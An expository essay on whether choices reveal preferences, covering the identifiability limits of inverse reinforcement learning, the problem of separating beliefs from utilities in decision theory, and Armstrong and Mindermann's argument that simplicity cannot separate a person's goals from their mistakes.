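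Most of these gaps do not matter to someone who wants only to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reaches a similar conclusion. In a fixed environment, all the reward functions that fit a softmax chooser, even the empty one made from logarithms of the choice probabilities, give the same difference in value between any two policies. Economists often pick one reward function by setting the reward for some reference action, such as doing nothing, to zero. This choice does not affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, but it can affect predictions about a new one.

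People usually want to infer values because conditions may change. The second row of the table includes an ambiguity that is easy to overlook. Suppose someone regularly goes to a café that has live music on half its evenings, without knowing beforehand which ones. Their choices show that an evening there is worth 2 to them on average. An evening with music could be worth 4 and a quiet one 0, or the reverse. If the café starts to have music on nine evenings in ten, the average rises to 3.6 in the first case and falls to 0.4 in the second. The old choices would also fit values of −96 for music and 100 for quiet, which would make the new average −76.4.

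Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the odds have changed in the new environment, then for any values we assign to the actions there, some reward function produces those values and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. The proof requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, and people do seem to care about that. In practice nobody would believe the −96, but, as with cake and death, the reasons for rejecting it don't come from the choices themselves.

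### Acting without knowing which reward is right

Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods pick one reward function from the feasible set, more or less arbitrarily, and then treat it as the true one. They propose using the whole set. For each possible action, their method calculates how much would be lost by taking it instead of the best action, under each reward function in the set. It then chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest.

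Suppose an assistant has to choose the commuter's route after the paths have been rerouted, and is considering only the two reward functions in the earlier table. Choosing the garden loses nothing if the true reward is right, but loses 3 if the alternative is right, because the garden would score −1 and the street 2. Choosing the street loses 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the street is the cautious choice. (An assistant that can choose at random does slightly better by taking the street three times out of four, which limits the expected loss to 0.75.) But the commuter wanted the garden, so this method can choose the wrong route in order to keep the possible loss small.

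Someone who thinks that people rarely hate railway platforms would choose the garden. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that nothing is known about which of the reward functions that fit the choices is more likely. Good background knowledge seems a lot to give up for a guarantee, but without any, it is hard to see what an assistant should rely on other than the worst case.

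Caution has limits too. The commuter's old behaviour would also fit a reward of 100 for the street and −100 for the west platform, or the reverse. If both are possible, either route might lose about 200, so no choice is safe. Lazzati and Metelli limit the possible loss by assuming that each reward lies between 0 and 1. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too large, one has to get more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

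### Predicting choices in new settings

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The system aims for as many good outcomes as possible, and it has learned exactly how well each treatment works among its current patients, two in five of whom have good blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who all have good blood pressure because they take a second drug.

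Nobody has seen how the other three patients in five would respond to treatment if their blood pressure were good. The system's world-model might imply that, with the second drug, B works for four patients in five and A for one, or that B works for two in five and A for four. Both world-models match all the records, but the system would choose B under the first and A under the second. The records narrow the range a little, since B's success rate among the new patients could be anywhere from 80 percentage points higher than A's to 40 points lower.

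Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision in settings like this, where some condition has been fixed from outside. Their test uses only quantities that the observer can estimate from past behaviour and its results, and it is more likely to succeed if the new condition was already common in the old setting. So past behaviour often constrains what an agent will do next. But whenever the test fails for a decision, two world-models fit the past equally well, and the decision is best under only one of them. Although the paper is about AI systems, the argument applies to any agent that acts on a picture of how things work, so a human doctor could be equally hard to predict.

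### People who are still finding out

A perfect chooser already knows which options are best, but real people often have to find out, like someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can learn about such a person's preferences. The person experiences how good each choice is, but the observer sees only the choices.

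In one version, the only assumption is that the person learns well enough that their average shortfall from always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the other options. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may stop watching comedies whether they find them dreadful or nearly as good as thrillers.

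The other version assumes that the person always follows the softmax rule and that their estimates of each option's value become accurate over time. An observer who knows b and has fixed a zero point can then, in the long run, recover all the values from how often the person chooses each option. This viewer keeps watching an occasional comedy, and the observer can infer how much the viewer likes comedies from how often they watch one.

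## Can choices separate what a person wants from what they believe?

Someone walks from their house to a café, finds it already closed, and walks home. Steinhardt and Evans use this case to show how an observer who assumes that people know everything relevant can misread their preferences. The observer would assume the person knew the café was closed and so didn't go for coffee, and would infer that the person likes walks.

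Hausman argues that preferences lead to choices only together with beliefs, which implies that one choice cannot reveal both. A long record of choices might reveal more, since someone who knows less than the observer thinks should eventually do something that shows it. Decision theorists have studied how far this works, and most of their results are discouraging.

### Only the product matters

Economists usually describe choice under uncertainty with *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability the person gives it. In this model, the person takes the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the walker thinks the café has a 50% chance of being open and would value a coffee there at 4. The trip is worth 2, minus the effort of walking. It would be worth the same to someone who was sure the café was open and valued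 the coffee at 2.

Offering people many different bets does not separate what they want from what they believe. Suppose Ana and Bo are betting on tomorrow's weather. Ana thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but she takes taxis when it rains, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her then. Bo values money equally in any weather but thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather.

| Bet | Worth to Ana | Worth to Bo |
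|---|---|---|
| $30 if dry | 1/2 × 30 = 15 | 1/3 × 30 = 10 |
| $40 if dry | 1/2 × 40 = 20 | 1/3 × 40 = 13.3 |
| $20 if it rains | 1/2 × (2 × 20) = 20 | 2/3 × 20 = 13.3 |
| $30 if it rains | 1/2 × (2 × 30) = 30 | 2/3 × 30 = 20 |

A bet that pays x if it is dry and y if it rains is worth x/2 + y to Ana and x/3 + 2y/3 to Bo. Bo's figure is always two-thirds of Ana's, so they rank all possible bets in the same order, and no record of their betting could show which of them expects rain.

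Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Take a person with beliefs p and utility u, and choose any other beliefs q that give every possible state of the world some chance. Then multiply the person's utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s). The product of probability and utility in that state is now

q(s) × (p(s)/q(s)) × u = p(s) × u

which is what it was before, so every bet keeps its value. An observer can therefore attribute any beliefs at all to Bo, as long as they rule out neither rain nor dry weather, and adjust his utilities to fit. When the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in this way, economists speak of *state-dependent utility*.

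### Savage's convention

A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 seems to contradict this. He listed conditions on a person's choices among bets and showed that, if the choices meet them, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a utility function, represents those choices. One condition is that someone who would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for a $100 prize would also rather bet on rain for any other prize. An observer can then conclude that the person thinks rain is more likely.

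Ana and Bo both meet Savage's conditions, and his method assigns each of them a probability of 2/3 for rain, which is correct for Bo but not for Ana. The method gives a unique probability because it uses a utility function that treats a prize as equally good in every state. Savage's conditions guarantee that some function of this kind fits a person's choices, but not that it is the person's actual utility function.

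Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that the probability is unique only relative to this convention. Their example, which Baccelli retells, uses bets in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the incumbent wins an election and two dollars if the challenger wins. A woman whose utility is proportional to her winnings is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if the incumbent wins and one that pays $100 if the challenger wins. If dollars are equally good to her whoever wins, she gives each candidate a probability of 1/2. But she is also indifferent between €200 if the incumbent wins and €100 if the challenger wins, so if euros are equally good to her whoever wins, she gives the challenger a probability of 2/3. Both descriptions fit all her bets. At most one of the currencies can have a constant value for her, and her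 choices do not show which, if either, does.

Frank Ramsey's older method starts with an event for which the person never minds swapping the prizes for its happening and not happening. Some of his followers take the event's probability to be 1/2. The woman's dollar bets meet this condition, but Baccelli shows that beliefs of 1/3 and 2/3 can produce the same bets. Ramsey himself also required that the person not care whether the event happens, but an observer cannot establish that from bets.

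### Mr Smith's bets

The best-known illustration is in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) adds that Mr Smith might be a surgeon whose opinion his wife wants before she decides. She asks a decision theorist to find out what Mr Smith believes by offering him bets on the operation.

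Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation, and that if she died he would enjoy everything half as much. Winning $100 if she lives is worth 1/2 × 100 = 50 to him, and winning $100 if she dies is worth 1/2 × 50 = 25. He is therefore indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions, so a theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way concludes that he puts her chances at 2/3. Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because of that figure, although her husband believes her chances are only 1/2.

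Now suppose that nothing would matter to him if she died. So he would rather have one dollar if she lives than any sum if she dies. These choices also meet Savage's conditions. The theorist concludes that the man is certain she will live, although he still thinks she is equally likely to live or die.

Sometimes the theorist can tell from the bets that the method has failed. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live, but would become more cautious after her death, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. The theorist offers him a choice between $100 if she dies and $100 if she lives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. The bet on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 to him and the other is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other and seems to think her death quite unlikely. But if the prize is $9, the bet on her death is worth 1.5 and the other is worth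 0.9, so he bets on her death. Changing the prize should not change his choice, so the theorist knows that something is wrong. This test would not detect the problem with the husband who would enjoy everything half as much, because he would make the same choice whatever the prize.

Savage answered by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different outcome from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". A finer description also made sense of the dinner guest who took the medium apple. But Savage's theorem requires that any outcome can occur in any state, so Mr Smith would have to consider a bet that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" if the operation fails. Baccelli objects that such bets are impossible and that the finer description rules out state-dependent utility by definition, even though insurance economists have good reasons to study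 it.

One could also give up on separating beliefs from utilities and record only their product, which is enough to predict a great deal of behaviour. That would not help Mrs Smith, who wants to know what her husband believes, because the product also reflects how he would grieve. The economist Jacques Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities, which is impossible to follow if nobody can tell the two apart. Helping the café walker also requires telling them apart, because a good helper would correct the walker's belief about the opening hours without trying to change the wish for coffee.

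### Bets on a coin

Betting works much better when the person has no stake in the event. Köszegi and Rabin describe a procedure that can then reveal the exact probability the person assigns to the event. The person names a number q between 0 and 1, and the experimenter draws another number r at random. If r is below q, the person wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the event happens. Otherwise, the person wins $1 with probability r if the event does not happen.

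If the person believes that the event has probability p, the bet on it wins with overall probability p(1 − r), and the bet against it wins with probability (1 − p)r. The bet on the event is better exactly when p is greater than r, so the best number to name is p. This also works for people who dislike risk, because the prize is always $1. It assumes that they prefer a higher chance of winning and that a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens.

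Suppose a gambler watching a fair coin uses this procedure to bet on tails. The gambler names 0.5 before any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails in a row. The gambler may have a false belief about the odds, or may know the odds and simply like to bet on a change. Köszegi and Rabin think the false belief is far more plausible and call the alternative preferences "wacky". Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, thinking that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

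Once an observer has identified this mistake, they can use it to help infer what the gambler wants. After six heads, the gambler chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the reverse. Let B and H be the utilities of blueberries and huckleberries. The gambler believes the probability of tails is 0.55, so the chosen arrangement is worth 0.55B + 0.45H to them and the reverse is worth 0.45B + 0.55H. The difference, 0.1(B − H), is positive only if B is greater than H, so the gambler prefers blueberries. The gambler's other choices fit this conclusion. After six tails, the gambler thinks heads is more likely and asks for blueberries on heads, and before any flips the gambler is indifferent between the two arrangements.

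An observer who assumed that the gambler knew the true odds could not explain these choices by a taste for either fruit, because with a fair coin both arrangements offer the same chance of each. An observer who thought that the gambler liked betting on changes could infer nothing about the gambler's taste for berries. The example supports the optimists' case, because a modest assumption about money lets an observer recover both a false belief and a preference that the belief had obscured.

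The assumption is modest because hardly anybody needs money more after tails than after heads. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge that it fails for an investor with savings in the stock market, who would be poorer after a crash and would value an extra dollar more. This investor's bets on a crash would partly reflect that need for money, so the investor would seem to consider a crash more likely than they do. Bets can also affect the event itself. An archer offered $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose, in which case the bet reveals little about the archer's confidence.

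### When the person has a stake

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about imaginary situations in which the probabilities are given. Suppose Mr Smith imagines that his wife's chances of survival are even, and says he would be equally happy with $50 if she lives or $100 if she dies. The stated chances are equal, so the difference in amounts must come from how much he values money in each case. He makes the same trade in his real bets, so he must also believe that her chances are even.

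Their theorem also requires Mr Smith to rank situations with different stated chances, such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" against "$0 and the operation has failed". Baccelli points out that nobody could face this as a choice, because his wife's survival is certain in one option and her death is certain in the other. Mr Smith's imaginary rankings must also agree with his real ones about which prizes are better if she lives and which are better if she dies. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the method can show that this is why he refuses to bet on her death, but it cannot recover the probability he gives it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) similarly requires a person to rank probability distributions over what would happen under each possible decision, and recovers their utilities from these rankings, up to units and a zero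 point.

Drèze wanted to use only choices that people could really face. His method changes the probabilities while the person's values stay the same. Suppose Mrs Smith will have a scan tomorrow, which is equally likely to be reassuring or worrying. Somebody offers to add $50 to Mr Smith's winnings if she lives and $100 if she dies, but he must decide now whether the offer will apply after a reassuring scan or after a worrying one. If he doesn't mind which, the offer must be worth as much to him when she will probably live as when she will probably die. That is possible only if $50 with his wife alive is worth the same to him as $100 after her death. Knowing this, an observer can work out from his ordinary bets that he thinks her chances are even.

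A person's own actions can change the probabilities too. In Drèze's example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make a storm less likely to break the mast, and tomorrow's forecast will change the probability of meeting the storm. Together, these two sources of variation are enough to separate the sailor's beliefs from his utilities, but neither is enough alone. With more possible outcomes, an observer needs more independent ways of shifting the probabilities, and Drèze admits that most situations are unlikely to provide enough of them. He also assumes that the probabilities of the forecasts are known, and that having a crew aboard does not change how much the sailor would mind losing the mast.

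The café observer can try a rougher version of the same idea by telling the walker when the café is closed. If the walker believes this and stays home during those hours, the earlier trip was probably for coffee.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adds a second event, called a proxy, in which the person has no stake once they know how the original event turned out. Suppose a fair draw decides whether surgeon A or surgeon B will operate, and Mr Smith will not care which of them it was once he knows whether his wife has lived. The observer first offers him bets on the surgeon that pay only if she lives. A dollar has the same value to him on both sides of such a bet, so his choices reveal how likely he thinks it is that A will have operated if she lives. Say the answer is 70%, and similar bets that pay only if she dies give 30%. If p is the probability he gives to her survival,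 then he must give surgeon A an overall probability of

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

He knows that the draw is fair, so this equals 0.5, and p is 0.5 as well.

The calculation would fail if Mr Smith thought the surgeons equally good, because the two percentages would be the same and p would drop out. It would also fail if money meant nothing to him after his wife's death, since he would not care about bets that pay only then. A harder problem is that if she died in surgeon A's hands, he might resent A and value money differently as a result. His bets on the surgeon would then mix belief and feeling, as his bets on the operation do, and an observer might not be able to tell this from the bets.

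### Whether choices can ever be enough

Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs evidence beyond choices, at least when the person cannot influence the event. This is hard to dispute for people like Ana and Bo, and he notes that even critics accept that ordinary choices cannot distinguish such cases. He extends the conclusion to people whose choices violate Savage's conditions, such as someone who would value x dollars at x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four things happened. He knows of no method that could recover this person's beliefs from ordinary bets, and he conjectures, but does not prove, that none exists. Few real people's values depend so heavily on what happens.

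Some people are so unsure of the odds that they have a range of probabilities in mind, and they may judge each bet by whichever of these is least favourable to it. They then use different probabilities for different bets, which gives an observer the kind of variation that Drèze obtains from crews and forecasts. Baccelli's 2019 paper shows that choices alone can sometimes reveal the whole range, if the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which bet it came from. The same assumption is not enough to identify the beliefs of someone who follows the standard theory of rational choice, maximising expected utility with a single probability for each state.

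Drèze and Tsakas do recover beliefs from choices, but only by assuming that some of the person's values stay fixed. They must assume, for example, that neither the scan nor the choice of surgeon changes what money would be worth to Mr Smith if his wife died. Baccelli therefore seems right that something besides choices is needed, though it need not be anything the person says. General knowledge about people and coins was enough to work out the gambler's taste in berries.

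Nobody has comparable general knowledge of how much a particular man would enjoy money after losing his wife. Instead of offering Mr Smith bets, we could ask him what he thinks his wife's chances of survival are. Economists have tended to prefer bets because they want the beliefs that people act on, and a husband might well state a more hopeful number than the one he believes.

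## Can choices separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make?

A chess player who loses a game may have wanted to win and played badly, or, less obviously, wanted to lose and played well. Her observer has an easier task than the theorist who offered Mr Smith bets, because she can see the whole board and so can't be wrong about hidden facts. Even so, every move she made fits both explanations. A coach who assumed she wanted to win would show her stronger moves, which wouldn't help if she was losing on purpose to cheer up her nephew.

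### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner covers all the skill, habit and error that lead from what the person wants to what the person does. Formally, a planner takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if

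p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, which is the best case for the observer. The observer can predict everything the person would do, so further watching would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Any reward function can be part of such a split. For any policy, such as the chess player's, we can define a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns that policy. Given a reward for losing, this planner still returns her policy, so the planner and that reward are together compatible with how she plays. The same is true of a reward for winning, or for moving the knights as often as possible. Even complete knowledge of her behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

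In Amin and Singh's method, an experimenter could learn what an agent wanted by moving the walls of a maze, but the method assumed that the agent always took the best route. Without that assumption, new mazes may not help, because the agent's choices could also be explained by a planner that ignores rewards and has a set response to each maze.

### Three explanations that always fit

Lena refuses cigarettes at home and accepts them at parties. Her friends think she wants to stop smoking but gives in when somebody offers her a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three other explanations, which they call degenerate, for any policy. The *indifferent* planner does what Lena does whatever the rewards are, so it can be paired with a reward of zero for everything. The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever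 Lena does. The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the negative of that reward function.

| | Friends' explanation | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home: refuse (what she does)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Home: smoke** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Party: smoke (what she does)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Party: refuse** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
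| **Planner** | Picks the best action at home, accepts any offer at parties | Ignores rewards | Picks the highest reward | Picks the lowest reward |

All four explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have very different implications for someone trying to help her. If her friends' explanation is right, the helper should keep cigarettes away from her at parties. If the indifferent explanation is right, nothing the helper does matters to her. If the greedy explanation is right, she never makes a mistake, so the helper should leave everything as it is. If the anti-greedy explanation is right, she gets everything wrong, so the helper should encourage her to smoke at home and refuse at parties.

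The split between wants and mistakes also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a system shows someone an advertisement and they buy the product. An observer who treats the buyer as rational throughout will conclude that the advertisement gave the buyer a new desire, which the purchase satisfied. If the observer instead thinks the advertisement disrupted the buyer's planning, they will conclude that the buyer still wants what they wanted before and has wasted their money.

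A cautious helper cannot avoid the problem by choosing a compromise. Suppose that, under some reward function R, the best plan available to the helper scores 10 and the worst scores 0, and the helper picks a plan that scores 4. If R is correct, the helper loses 6. If the correct reward function is −R, the same plan scores −4 and the best available plan scores 0, so the helper loses 4. The two losses add up to 10 whatever plan the helper picks, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

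Economists and computer scientists call such a loss *regret*. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy a system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to this problem. This worst case may be very unlikely, but behaviour alone cannot exclude it.

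### Why simplicity does not help

Strange explanations fit the data in every field. The theory that the sun rises every day fits all past sunrises, and so does the theory that it rises every day until next Tuesday and then stops. Scientists use Occam's razor to reject theories like the second because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that Occam's razor does not rule out Lena's odd planners.

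They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Lena's behaviour is a million bits long. Any compatible pair of planner and reward function can also reproduce her behaviour with an added instruction, say 50 bits long, to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,950 bits, because otherwise the pair plus the instruction would be a shorter program for her behaviour.

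Each degenerate pair is the million-bit program plus a short addition. The indifferent pair adds a reward that is always zero and an instruction to ignore it. The greedy pair adds a rule that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for anything else, and an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds the same rule and instruction, with two minus signs. If these additions take at most 100 bits, all three pairs are within 150 bits of the shortest possible pair.

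Flipping signs can turn even a sensible explanation into an opposite one that fits the same choices. Suppose the chess player wants to win but looks only two moves ahead. If we put a minus sign in front of the reward function, so that she wants to lose, and another in the planner, so that it treats every reward as its opposite, the minus signs cancel and she makes the same moves. The new reward function and planner are together at most a few symbols longer than the old ones, and may be no longer at all, since "find the highest reward" and "find the lowest reward" are equally short instructions.

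These arguments depend on the programming language. In a language that used the single symbol 0 for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest explanation. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if steps such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign take only a short program. For reasonable languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible length and that flipping both signs hardly changes a pair's length. They argue, without a formal proof, that ordinary languages are reasonable. This seems hard to deny, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

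Their least secure step is the claim that a sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, which they call a conjecture. A sensible pair has to specify how large each of a person's biases is in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour in a 1984 study, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals without finding one.

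Sceptics can reply that behaviour is complicated too. If people act as they do because they pursue certain goals with certain limitations, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain those goals and limitations, and the sensible pair would then be about as short as any other. Physicists have not given up on simplicity even though physics also has degenerate explanations, such as the claim that the universe began empty and the laws of nature are a list of everything that has happened since.

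The best answer is that a sensible pair also contains a judgement about whether each choice was a mistake. For example, paying more for chocolate is a mistake if the reason is a social security number, but not if the chocolate tastes better. Unless a short rule can derive all these judgements from the behaviour, they make the pair longer. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

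The argument from flipped signs does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose the sensible pair is the shortest and its negative is 5 bits longer. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, which gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair. No later observation could change those odds, and a different programming language might reverse them. They seem a poor basis for deciding whether somebody wants to win or to lose.

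Other measures of simplicity do no better. If programs also count as more complex when they take longer to run, the indifferent pair still counts as simple, since running it takes about as long as computing the behaviour itself. Keeping only the reward function simple favours a reward of zero, and keeping only the planner simple favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow some combinations of them, such as using the indifferent pair for half of the situations and the greedy pair for the rest.

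Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply these *normative assumptions*. They see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some normative assumptions.

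### Better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version of the problem because no real observer has such advantages, and he thought researchers had made very little progress even on it.

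Christiano's argument starts from why we infer goals. If a system only has to match an expert, it can copy what the expert does, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But people also want systems that make better decisions than any expert. A perfect model of the chess player would predict her blunders too, so a system that followed it would play only as well as she does. To play better, it has to identify which of her moves to discard. Any improvement therefore depends on its model of her mistakes, and predicting her moves accurately does not show that this model is right.

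Simple models of error can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving. Christiano doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that a scientific account of the brain would identify what a person wants. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a helper to pursue.

He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and there is some evidence that it has. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave pairs of life stories to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But correctly predicting that someone will pick a life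 with more money and less free time doesn't show whether they would regret it.

### Would anyone believe the odd explanations?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to found inverse reinforcement learning, has questioned whether any of this matters in practice. Armstrong reports his objection in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. When Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he could in theory have been trying to lose and blundered into a win, but it would be ridiculous to think so.

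Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous, but thinks this is because everyone knows Kasparov was playing in public for a large sum of money. If he were playing his young daughter for Monopoly money, it would be reasonable to suspect that he was not trying his hardest to win. People judge the two games differently because of what they know about fathers, reputations and money, and a system that had only a record of the moves would lack that knowledge.

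Russell's objection shows that observers need not treat all compatible explanations as equally likely. The single assumption that people are better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite rules out the anti-greedy planner and the champion who wins by accident. But this is already a normative assumption, and many explanations remain compatible with it. Lena's friends still cannot use it to determine whether she enjoys smoking at parties or gives in to pressure.

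Sometimes two opposite desires are both believable explanations for the same choice. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

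Examining Alice's brain might show whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win. She wanted the money if she estimated her chances from the cards and called because her chances looked good, but she wanted Bob to win if she judged her chances from his manner and called because they looked bad. To tell which happened, the observer would have to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning, and identifying that part also requires interpretation. The observer could also watch her play a hand when she knows Bob's cards, and assume that she wants the same thing in both hands.

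### People with limited time and attention

One could also restrict the planners to those that fit theories of *bounded rationality*, which hold that people do roughly as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention. Someone who reliably does the opposite of what they want does not fit these theories. Softmax choice does not fit them well either because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the value of every action exactly.

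*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning, acting for a while and then planning again. Because the model allows for poor plans, the program can infer a person's goal from actions that are far from the best way to reach it. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that a person who walked into a dead end had meant to go there.

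Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who notice only some of the objects around them and have different biases in attention. They tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 short drives. A tendency to overlook traffic cones was fairly easy to recover, but a tendency to overlook parked cars was harder, because a collision is so serious that drivers usually pay attention to parked cars despite the bias.

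One method for inferring a driver's mistakes takes the driver's goals as known. Reaching the destination scores 100, hitting a cone scores -10, and hitting a parked car scores -100. Driving on ice has no penalty in itself, but it may make the car slide. If a driver crosses a patch of ice beside a row of parked cars, the method can infer that the driver overlooked the ice. An observer who did not know the driver's goals would also have to consider that the driver might enjoy sliding.

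Even with a good theory of limited thinking, the observer must decide what counts as a limit. Suppose someone signs a contract without reading it because reading takes effort. If the effort is a limit on the planner, the person wants to know the terms, and a helper should summarise them. If it is part of the reward function, the person would rather have a free evening than know the terms, and has made no mistake. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer must make a normative assumption about whether the effort keeps the person from getting what they want or avoiding it is part of what they want.

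Some theories of limited thinking leave so much room that any values fit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers a person who chooses between pairs of options. The logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other is

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of taking the first option. If β and η can vary from pair to pair, an observer can pick any values and any levels of attention, and then choose each η to make up the difference. If there are no default tendencies, the option that the person usually picks must be the better one. But an even split could still mean that the options are equally good or that the person cannot see a large difference between them.

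Measurements other than choices, such as response time, can help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. The experimenters knew the right answers because they had set the angles themselves, but nobody has a right answer to check against for how much Lena values a cigarette.

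### Learning from tasks with known goals

Sometimes researchers already have a good idea of what a person wants. Rawat and Rust describe models of tennis that give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, researchers can use the server's choices to study something else, such as what the server believes. They could also study the server's mistakes and use what they learn to infer people's goals when those goals are unknown.

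Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to separate what simulated people want from the mistakes they make. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can tell that the student wanted to finish on time. Shah and colleagues wanted a system to discover such biases without being given a list of them.

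They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because a planner that always seeks the worst outcome could also plan the same way in every task. So they also assumed either that the system knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. For the second option, they first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

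The simulated people moved around grids of 196 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The system inferred the rewards, and Shah and colleagues measured how much of the best possible score a perfect planner would get by using the inferred rewards.

| Assumption about the planner | Average share of the best score |
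|---|---|
| Perfect | 67% |
| Softmax | 80% |
| Learned, with known rewards in some tasks | 90% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 85–86% |
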